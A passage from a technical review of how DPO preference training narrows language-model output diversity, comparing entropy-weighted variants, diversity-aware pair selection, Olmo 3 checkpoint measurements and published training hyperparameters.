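| Reverse KL (DPO) | 67.2% | 12.25 | 0.880 | 0.151 |
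| Jensen-Shannon | 66.8% | 12.31 | 0.878 | 0.159 |
| α-divergence, α = 0.5 | 61.7% | 12.90 | 0.841 | 0.206 |
| Forward KL | 54.3% | 13.01 | 0.834 | 0.210 |

The penalty's form therefore affects how much entropy remains, and DPO's form leaves the least. But most of the extra variety came with much lower accuracy. All the published accuracies are multiples of 1/256, which suggests a test on 256 pairs and a standard error of about 3 points. If so, the forward KL's 54.3% is hard to distinguish from guessing. A model that has learned almost nothing from its pairs will keep most of its variety. The Jensen-Shannon penalty barely reduced accuracy, but it also added almost no variety.

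Developers can also adjust variety after training through the sampling temperature $t$. Every logit is divided by $t$ before the probabilities are computed, so a temperature above 1 flattens each next-token distribution and one below 1 sharpens it. Wang and colleagues sampled at 0.6, 1 and 1.4. However, their accuracy figures measure how a model ranks pairs, which doesn't depend on sampling, so they don't show whether a DPO model at a higher temperature would have written equally varied text of better quality.

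### Giving entropy its own weight

Two methods keep the KL divergence but separate its entropy term from its cross-entropy term. Soft Preference Learning, the method of Slocum and colleagues, usually gives entropy more weight than DPO does. H-DPO, which Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2025), in *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, mostly gives it less. With $\kappa$ for the weight on entropy relative to the weight on cross-entropy, both use the same loss:

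$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\kappa\Delta_\theta-\Delta_{\text{ref}})\big).$$

As before, $\Delta_\theta$ is the chosen response's log-probability minus the rejected one's under the trained model, and $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ is the same difference under the reference. Slocum and colleagues write $\alpha$ for $\kappa\beta$, while Omura and colleagues write $\alpha$ for $\kappa$. Setting $\kappa=1$ gives DPO. When preferences are known exactly, the best model's probability for each whole response is DPO's probability raised to the power $1/\kappa$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

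This makes $\kappa$ a temperature for whole responses rather than for individual tokens. Suppose a reply can begin with A (probability 0.4), which has one continuation, or B (probability 0.6), which has two, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The three complete replies then have probabilities of 0.40, 0.42 and 0.18. Setting $\kappa=2$ changes these to 0.37, 0.38 and 0.25 and keeps their order. A token temperature of 2 instead gives 0.45, 0.33 and 0.22, which makes the A reply the most likely. Over hundreds of tokens, such distortions can accumulate until the text is nonsensical.

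The weight $\kappa$ also matters for pairs with a single label. For the earlier pair with reference log-probabilities of −80 and −75, DPO at $\beta=0.1$ reaches a margin of 4.6 when the chosen response leads by 41 units of log-probability. With $\kappa=2$, a lead of 20.5 gives the same margin. A larger $\kappa$ therefore makes the model less extreme at a given training loss, but it does not remove the incentive to overfit, because the loss still has no minimum at a finite lead.

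### More entropy for chat and hard problems

Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on HH-RLHF for 5,000 steps with $\beta=0.1$ and $\kappa$ between 1 and 11. They compared the results with ordinary DPO at token temperatures from 1 to 1.5. They also tried three sampling rules that discard improbable tokens and so allow higher temperatures. To measure diversity, they sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts.

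Plotting three measures of quality against three measures of diversity gave nine comparisons. Soft Preference Learning had a better trade-off than raising DPO's temperature in all nine, and also beat the other sampling rules in six. The quality of its output also fell as $\kappa$ increased, but the output never became mostly nonsensical, as DPO's did at high temperatures. When asked for a two-sentence story about a doctor, the DPO model at a temperature of 1.4 produced many strings that weren't words.

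In a second experiment they trained a Mistral model on UltraFeedback and sampled 128 attempts at each mathematics problem. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems. On the hard problems in GSM8K, Soft Preference Learning beat DPO by 10% and DPO with a raised temperature by 4%. It matched DPO's 128-attempt result with 84 attempts. When the model's usual approach doesn't solve a problem, extra attempts help only if they use a different approach.

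The extra entropy also made the model's confidence more accurate. DPO made the model more overconfident on two sets of multiple-choice questions. Values of $\kappa$ slightly above 1 reduced this overconfidence and gave a few more correct answers than DPO.

### Less entropy for single answers

Omura and colleagues see reduced entropy as a benefit. If the reference model has two clusters of good answers with poor ones in between, a trained model that cannot represent both clusters may also give probability to the poor answers. To illustrate this, they fitted a single bell curve to a distribution with two peaks. Minimising the KL divergence placed the curve across both peaks and the valley between them, whereas reducing the weight on entropy moved it onto one peak. They also note that developers often sample at temperatures below 1, which sharpens the model's distribution after training. H-DPO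 makes this sharpening part of the training objective.

Omura and colleagues tested the method with Zephyr's recipe and trained with three random seeds. They measured entropy and self-BLEU at a temperature of 1. HumanEval contains programming problems, and IFEval contains instructions, where a program can check whether the model followed them.

| κ | Entropy | Self-BLEU | GSM8K | HumanEval | IFEval |
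|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.72 | 0.252 | – | – | – |
| 1.1 | 1.48 | 0.293 | – | – | – |
| 1 (DPO) | 1.32 | 0.326 | 26.4% | 28.8% | 59.6% |
| 0.95 | 1.22 | 0.339 | 27.8% | 30.7% | 60.2% |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 0.364 | 28.8% | 29.6% | 60.9% |
| 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.391 | 28.7% | 27.8% | 59.9% |

Entropy follows $\kappa$ closely, which is good evidence that the entropy term itself causes the changes in entropy. The accuracy gains are small. On GSM8K they are about as large as the reported spread between seeds, although the improvement on HumanEval at $\kappa=0.95$ is clearer.

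The two groups agree that the number of attempts matters. On HumanEval, H-DPO achieved the best coverage with $\kappa=1.1$ when the model had more than 100 attempts per problem, but less entropy was better for a single attempt. On GSM8K, however, Omura and colleagues found that pass@k generally improved as $\kappa$ fell, even with many attempts. Slocum and colleagues found that higher values helped only on the hardest problems, and an average over the whole test could hide this advantage.

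Their comparisons with sampling temperature are harder to reconcile. Omura and colleagues varied the temperature on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, and found that a model with a smaller $\kappa$ had more entropy than DPO at the same accuracy, because it lost less accuracy at high temperatures. Slocum and colleagues recommended the opposite for chat, where a larger $\kappa$ at a temperature of 1 beat DPO at a higher temperature. They may disagree because variety on multiple-choice questions is mostly in the wording of the reasoning, while in chat it includes the content of the reply. However, neither group tested the other's range of $\kappa$.

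Omura and colleagues suggest that a team with an existing DPO model try a lower sampling temperature on its own task before retraining. If results improve, a $\kappa$ slightly below 1 is worth trying. If they get worse, the task probably needs more variety and a larger $\kappa$.

### Choosing pairs for variety

Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO) keeps the DPO loss but changes how preference pairs are selected. For each prompt, Lanchantin and colleagues sample many responses and score them with a reward model. The chosen pool contains responses in the top fraction $\rho$ of the score range, and the rejected pool contains those in the bottom fraction $\rho$. DivPO then pairs the most unusual response in the chosen pool with the least unusual one in the rejected pool. It can measure how unusual a response is by its probability under the model, by the frequency of its words, or by using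 another language model as a judge.

In the persona experiment, every valid response had the same reward, so both pools contained all valid responses. The pairs taught the model to prefer rare personas to common ones. The researchers also added some pairs of valid and invalid responses to keep the format correct. Offline DivPO raised diversity to about 45%, compared with 20% for offline DPO. Online DivPO reached 54%, compared with 9% for online DPO. Nearly all responses from these models were valid, so the gap isn't due to differences in sample size.

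This result agrees with Pan and colleagues' formula, since unusual answers were more common among the chosen responses than the rejected ones. The same loss can therefore lead to either collapse or more varied answers, depending on the preference pairs.

In a second task, the model had to list five words that might appear in a story with a given title. Lanchantin and colleagues used 5,000 titles for training and sampled 100 responses to each. With $\rho=30\%$, DivPO's output was 74.6% more diverse than DPO's, but its quality score was 6.4% lower. For 16 answers to the title "The Eyes of the World", DivPO produced 58 different words and DPO produced 31, with the same average quality. The researchers also varied $\beta$ in DPO and the sampling temperature of the starting model. At any given quality, neither adjustment produced more variety than DivPO. This suggests that choosing better preference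 pairs preserves variety more efficiently than a stronger pull towards the reference model. However, the same reward model selected the pairs and scored the results, which may have inflated the scores of all the trained models.

DivPO can be hard to apply to pairs that people have already labelled, because it needs many scored responses per prompt. It also helped much less in an experiment with agents, language models that carry out a task in several steps. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training*, trained Qwen3-1.7B on two game-like environments and a simulated online shop. They went back to a point partway through each successful run and had a much larger model try other actions from there. They labelled each alternative a success or a failure according to how its run ended.

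Direct Diversity Optimization (DDO) trains on these branches. It uses the DPO loss when one branch succeeded and the other failed. When both succeeded, it sets a finite target between the reference model's odds and even odds:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)}=\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\right)^{1/2}.$$

If the reference model takes one successful action 16 times as often as another, the target ratio is 4 to 1. Moving the model away from that ratio in either direction raises the loss, as with a pair on which judges disagree.

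The table shows averages over the three environments. Coverage is the number of distinct successful strategies divided by the number of attempts.

| Model | Sampling temperature | Success | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.6 | 66% | 0.36 |
| DPO | 0.6 | 68% | 0.31 |
| DPO with DivPO-style pairs, selected by probability | 0.6 | 69% | 0.33 |
| DDO | 0.6 | 76% | 0.40 |
| DPO | 1.5 | 67% | 0.39 |

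DPO slightly improved success but reduced coverage below its reference model's. DivPO-style selection changed little, perhaps because each pair here contrasted a success with a failure. In the persona task, however, both responses in a pair could be valid and differ only in how common they were.

DDO had the highest success and coverage. When the researchers replaced one action in a successful run, DDO recovered in 75.2% of cases and DPO in 69.7%. But a model that succeeds more often has more chances to show different strategies. Dividing average coverage by average success gives about 0.55 for the reference, 0.46 for DPO and 0.53 for DDO, so DDO roughly preserved the variety among successful runs but did not increase it.

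Ko and colleagues describe raising the temperature as a way to increase coverage while sacrificing success, but in their figures success barely fell. Raising DPO's temperature from 0.6 to 1.5 increased coverage from 0.31 to 0.39 and reduced success by only one point. The DPO model could still find most of the alternative strategies, though it rarely used them at the lower temperature.

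## Measurements of released models

The experiments above used models trained specifically to study DPO. Released models have usually been through several training stages on much larger datasets, and DPO is only one of those stages. The Allen Institute for AI publishes a checkpoint of its Olmo models after every stage, so outside researchers can sample from each one and see where variety disappears. In April 2026, Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, all with 7 billion parameters.

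### Three lines from one base model

The checkpoints form three lines that start from the same base model, which had not been trained to follow instructions. Think models write out their reasoning before answering. They went through supervised fine-tuning on about 2.3 million examples with answers written by two other models, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. Instruct models answer directly and went through the same three stages, but their fine-tuning examples came from a wider range of sources. RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

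Karouzos and colleagues tested every checkpoint on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and contested questions. Most tasks had 500 prompts, and they sampled 16 answers to each prompt at a temperature of 0.6. They removed the written-out reasoning, so the scores cover only the final answers. Their main measure was semantic diversity, the average distance between the answers' vectors. They also computed a lexical score, the Vendi score and a logical score based on whether a classifier judged pairs of answers to imply or contradict each other.

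The table shows changes in semantic diversity as percentages of the base model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Line | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The average Vendi score fell from about 3.4 for the base model to about 1.8 for the final Think and Instruct models, so 16 answers effectively contained fewer than two distinct ones. Wording often became more varied even as the diversity of meaning fell. On story prompts, DPO raised the Instruct model's lexical diversity score from 0.72 to 0.80, while its semantic diversity fell from 0.276 to 0.225. Shypula and colleagues had seen the same combination in other model families.

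Fine-tuning for the Instruct line started from the fine-tuned Think checkpoint rather than the base model. That checkpoint had already lost 62% of the base model's diversity, and the Instruct fine-tuning raised diversity from 38% to 62% of the base model's level. The −38 in the Instruct row is therefore the net result of two rounds of fine-tuning. It is unknown how much diversity would remain if the base model were fine-tuned directly on the Instruct data.

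### Why DPO removed 4% in one line and 23% in the other

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to how much diversity each model had when DPO began. The Think model had already collapsed, while the Instruct model was still diverse. The results for individual tasks support this explanation. Most of the Instruct line's loss at the DPO stage came from six tasks: two sets of news summaries, algebra, geometry, questions that invite common misconceptions, and predicting a program's output. Before DPO, the model had kept between 63% and 93% of the base model's diversity on these tasks, and DPO removed 49 percentage points on average. On the other nine tasks, the average loss was between 6 and 7 points.

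But this can't be the whole explanation. The Think model lost about 11% of the diversity it had when DPO began, while the Instruct model lost 37%.

The researchers suggest that in a collapsed model the chosen and rejected responses both lie close to the model's usual answer, which makes the gradients small. This explanation doesn't match the DPO gradient, whose weight shrinks only as the margin grows. The responses in the pairs also came from other models. According to the developers' report, *Olmo 3* (2025), a model with 32 billion parameters wrote the chosen responses for the Think line and one with 0.6 billion wrote the rejected ones. In Ren and Sutherland's experiments, longer fine-tuning made a model more peaked, and its log-probability then fell faster under DPO rather than more slowly.

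The learning rate offers a simpler explanation. The developers used $8\times10^{-8}$ for the 7-billion-parameter Think model and $1\times10^{-6}$ for the Instruct model, which is 12.5 times as high. They also trained Think on 150,000 pairs and Instruct on 260,000. (Karouzos and colleagues give roughly 200,000 for Think, but that is the size of the full dataset.) The Instruct model therefore probably moved much further from its reference. Its pairs also differed in that some contained multi-turn conversations and some had been judged by a GPT model.

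Data, starting point and training settings all changed together, so the comparison cannot show which mattered most. Finding out would require running DPO on both fine-tuned checkpoints with the same pairs and settings. The results also come from only one model family at one size. They cannot be used to predict what happens with small datasets, because even the smaller set was 50 times as large as the team's 3,000 pairs and training went through it only once.

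DPO increased diversity in four cases. In the Think line, semantic diversity rose from 0.054 to 0.061 on algebra, from 0.107 to 0.114 on geometry and from 0.081 to 0.084 on MBPP, a set of short programming problems. These increases are too small to be strong evidence. The Instruct model's increase on GSM8K, from 0.105 to 0.141, was larger. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO can partly correct a model that fine-tuning has collapsed. This explanation fits the Think line better than the Instruct result, because before DPO the Instruct model had kept 61% of the base model's diversity on GSM8K, close to its average across tasks.

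### Fewer mistakes or fewer good answers

Karouzos and colleagues tried to separate a loss of variety in mistakes, which is harmless, from a loss of variety in correct answers. On six tasks with checkable answers, they measured diversity over all 16 answers and again over only the correct ones. They then calculated how much of the total drop in diversity from the base model also appeared among the correct answers.

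The share was 83% on IFEval, between 57% and 64% on the three mathematics tasks, 38% on MBPP and less than 10% on HumanEval. Almost all the variety lost on HumanEval was therefore among wrong programs, which is unsurprising because the base model solved fewer than 2% of the problems per attempt. The MBPP figure is less certain, because the averages in the paper's appendix imply about 62%.

These shares cover all of post-training. The same appendix also makes it possible to isolate the DPO stage, shown here for the Instruct line.

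| Task | Diversity, all answers | Diversity, correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.105 → 0.141 | 0.098 → 0.137 | 73% → 77% |
| Algebra | 0.132 → 0.071 | 0.110 → 0.067 | 56% → 51% |
| Geometry | 0.179 → 0.096 | 0.140 → 0.082 | 26% → 23% |
| HumanEval | 0.112 → 0.095 | 0.109 → 0.095 | 63% → 73% |
| MBPP | 0.111 → 0.073 | 0.098 → 0.059 | 32% → 33% |
| IFEval | 0.172 → 0.154 | 0.171 → 0.155 | 79% → 79% |

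Wherever diversity fell, at least 70% of the fall also appeared among the correct answers, so improved accuracy cannot explain most of the diversity DPO removed on these tasks. The algebra and geometry rows need some caution because Karouzos and colleagues found slightly lower accuracy after DPO, while the developers report that the same stage raised the model's score on MATH, a broader set of competition problems, from 65.1% to 79.6%. If the two groups extracted final answers differently, some correct answers may have counted as wrong.

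Narrowing among correct answers matters when a user samples several answers and takes the most common one. On GSM8K, voting among 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and the final Think model's by 0.4, but the Think model was already at 93%. In a fairer comparison, between two models that each got about 49% on algebra, an RL-Zero model gained 15 points from voting and the Think model with its written reasoning switched off gained 7. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were about twice as varied.

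Trading diversity for quality looks more favourable on summaries, since few readers would want 16 different summaries of one article if most of them were poor. DPO cut the Instruct model's semantic diversity on one set of news articles by two thirds. Over the same stage, the share of its summaries that a language-model judge preferred to the reference summaries rose from 20% to 95%.

None of these scores measures entropy, which also counts paraphrases, and sampling at temperature 0.6 hides some of the variety a model would show at 1. The developers compared entropy directly in the Think line and found that it was lower after DPO than after fine-tuning alone. Yet after DPO the model was more likely to find a correct solution to problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, at every number of attempts up to 32 (pass@k).

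### A steeper drop in stories

In *Mind the Gap*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025) had earlier identified DPO as the main cause of lost diversity. They studied two older models, OLMo 7B from July 2024 and OLMo 2 7B, on 53 writing prompts from Reddit. Each model wrote 50 stories per prompt at a temperature of 1. Diversity fell after fine-tuning and again after DPO, while a final stage of reinforcement learning changed it little.

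On the same kind of task, Karouzos and colleagues found that most of the loss of diversity occurred during fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the Instruct model's stories were 49% less semantically diverse than the base model's, and DPO removed another 9%. For the Think model, the figures were 56% and 6%.

The choice of measure accounts for some of the disagreement. Peeperkorn and colleagues base their case against DPO mainly on two scores that compare the pooled stories from all prompts with stories by people. For one of these, recall, a neural network turns each story into a vector, and the score is the share of human stories whose vectors lie close to that of at least one machine-written story. Karouzos and colleagues instead compared answers to the same prompt, which is closer to what entropy collapse means.

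Peeperkorn and colleagues found that precision, the share of machine-written stories that lie close to human ones, was higher in instruction-trained models than in their base models. If recall had fallen only because the trained models had adopted a polished style that Reddit users don't share, precision should have fallen as well. The trained models' stories therefore resembled human stories but covered a smaller part of their range.

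The researchers also had to give each story a beginning, because base models often fail to write a story when asked. Each of the 50 samples for a prompt continued the first 20 tokens of a different human-written story. These openings add variety that did not come from the model, so the measured loss of variety may understate what a user sees when sending the same prompt repeatedly.

The fine-tuning data may also explain part of the difference. A model fine-tuned on varied examples retains more of its variety when DPO begins. This pattern appeared within Olmo 3, and the older models were not fine-tuned on the outputs of two teacher models, as the Think line was.

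Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at sampling time alone cannot undo the collapse, because variety didn't return when they switched off the Think models' written reasoning. Peeperkorn and colleagues recovered some of the lost diversity with a different method. At each token, they kept only the candidates that make up the top 95% of the trained model's probability, then averaged the log-probabilities of the trained and base models. Diversity among stories for the same prompt rose for four of five models, all but Llama 3.1 8B, which had lost the least diversity in training. Precision did not fall.

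The team could try a version of this with its own reference model. If a DPO model has reached the optimum $\pi^*$, averaging log-probabilities over whole responses gives

$$\sqrt{\pi^*(y\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/(2\beta)},$$

which is the optimum for a $\beta$ twice as large. Averaging one token at a time only approximates this, and it requires running two models at once. But it would give the team some idea of what a stronger pull towards the reference would do, without another training run.

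### DPO before or after online training

Loss of variety also matters to developers who plan online reinforcement learning, because a model cannot learn from an approach it never tries. Meta's announcement of its Llama 4 models, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), gives this as a reason for changing the order of training. It states that supervised fine-tuning and DPO "can over-constrain the model", which restricts exploration during online training and lowers accuracy, particularly in reasoning, coding and mathematics.

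Meta trained Llama 4 Maverick with light fine-tuning, then online reinforcement learning, and finally a light round of DPO to correct remaining problems with response quality. It also discarded more than half of the fine-tuning data, which other Llama models had labelled as easy. By contrast, Llama 3, released the year before, went through six rounds of fine-tuning and DPO with no online reinforcement learning, according to course slides by Lambert and Timbers.

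Meta's statement is useful evidence of what a large developer saw in its own training, but it includes no measurements and does not separate the effect of DPO from that of fine-tuning. Results from the Think line suggest that fine-tuning can cause nearly all of the constraint.

The Olmo 3 developers tested whether to use DPO before reinforcement learning in their 7-billion-parameter Think model, and kept it. The scores below are benchmark averages, with 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning and one evaluation run for each model.

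| Starting point | Before reinforcement learning | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 70.1 | 71.9 | 1.8 |
| Fine-tuning and DPO | 72.7 | 74.1 | 1.4 |

The DPO model started and finished higher. It gained slightly less from reinforcement learning, as expected if DPO restricts exploration a little, though the difference in gains is small enough to be noise. A longer run might favour the more varied starting point, since the developers found that their 32-billion-parameter Think model was still improving after 2,300 steps. Meta's models were also much larger and were trained with a different pipeline, so both groups may be right about their own models.

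### The settings developers publish

Other recent training recipes end with DPO. *SmolLM2* (2025), a report on a small open model, describes it as the final stage, after fine-tuning. *OffSeeker* (2026), a report on a web research agent, describes using DPO instead of online reinforcement learning to avoid the cost. The fine-tuned model attempted each task several times, another language model scored the attempts, and each of the two best was paired with each of the two worst, giving about 21,000 pairs. Each attempt could appear in two pairs, so the data contain less independent information than 21,000 unrelated pairs would.

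The table compares the settings of three recent models with those in *OLMo* (2024), the report on the first model of that family.

| Model | Passes over the pairs | β | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First OLMo | 3 | 0.1 | $5\times10^{-7}$ |
| SmolLM2 | 2 | 0.5 | $1\times10^{-6}$ |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | 1 | 5, length-normalised | $1\times10^{-6}$ |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 1 | 5, length-normalised | $8\times10^{-8}$ |

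A $\beta$ of 5 looks like an extremely strong pull towards the reference, but the Olmo 3 loss divides each log ratio by the number of tokens in the response:

$$m=\beta\left[\frac{\rho_\theta(y_w)}{|y_w|}-\frac{\rho_\theta(y_l)}{|y_l|}\right].$$

If both responses have $L$ tokens, the length-normalised loss is the same as ordinary DPO with a coefficient of $\beta/L$. With $\beta=5$, the equivalent coefficient is 0.05 for responses of 100 tokens, 0.01 for 500 tokens and 0.001 for 5,000 tokens, a plausible length for written-out reasoning. SmolLM2's coefficient of 0.5 is therefore a stronger constraint by a factor of 10 at 100 tokens and 50 at 500. Under the length-normalised loss with $\beta=5$, reducing the loss on a pair to 0.01 takes an average log-ratio gap of 0.92 per token, whatever the length of the responses.

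Olmo 3 took its length-normalised DPO loss from *Tulu 3* (2024), which compared it with ordinary DPO and with SimPO, a loss that uses no reference model. Only the length-normalised loss improved on the starting checkpoint overall. *Tulu 3* chose it for its benchmark results, not because it preserved variety.

Olmo 3's developers treat the number of pairs as another setting to tune. They tested sets of different sizes, and scores on AlpacaEval and a set of logic puzzles rose until about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs. Beyond that, more pairs did not help or made the results worse. Scores on AIME had not yet levelled off at that point. Because training went through each set only once, as in Rafailov and colleagues' run on Reddit summaries, repeated pairs cannot explain the decline. Larger sets also meant more updates, so the peak shows how far the model could be optimised before these scores stopped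 improving, rather than how many pairs a team needs to collect.

The Olmo 3 developers also made sure that the two responses in a pair differed clearly in quality. This approach came from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), whose experiments likewise used one pass. When the developers updated an older method by having stronger models write the responses, the average benchmark score was 55.4, no better than the 55.5 with the old pairs. Adding responses from weak models and always rejecting the worst one raised the average to 57.4. The developers suspect that the strong models' responses had been too similar in quality. This agrees with Razin and colleagues' refusal experiments, but it is harder to reconcile with Pan and colleagues' finding about rejected responses.

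*EngGPT2* (2026) used a DPO variant called APO, whose loss scores responses by their advantage relative to a reference model. It then merged several checkpoints from the training run to combine strengths that had appeared at different times. Merging also makes the released model less dependent on stopping training at the right moment.

These choices mostly guard against over-optimisation. Making few passes, tuning the number of pairs and selecting checkpoints on benchmarks all limit how long the model trains on its pairs or how much harm extra training does. Olmo 3's developers also read sample responses before choosing a checkpoint, and limited the difference in length between the two responses in chat pairs because the model otherwise became too wordy. Meta's decision to move DPO to the end is the clearest example here of a developer protecting variety, but it does so only during online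 training, not in the model that users receive.

A team with 3,000 pairs could not safely copy any of these settings. Mahadik, Golebiowski and Salinas (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, trained models of several sizes from one family over a dense grid of settings. The best learning rate changed with model size, and the best settings for one dataset did not carry over to another. Similarly, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports needing much higher learning rates than the Tulu 3 recipe had used for Llama 3.1. Mahadik and colleagues also found that the settings with the lowest validation loss were only weakly related to those with the best benchmark results. They recommend tuning for the particular model, dataset and goal, and using intermediate checkpoints to reduce the compute needed for the search. A team that wants varied answers would also have to measure variety at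 those checkpoints, because a search based on benchmark scores alone could select a model whose answers had lost their variety.
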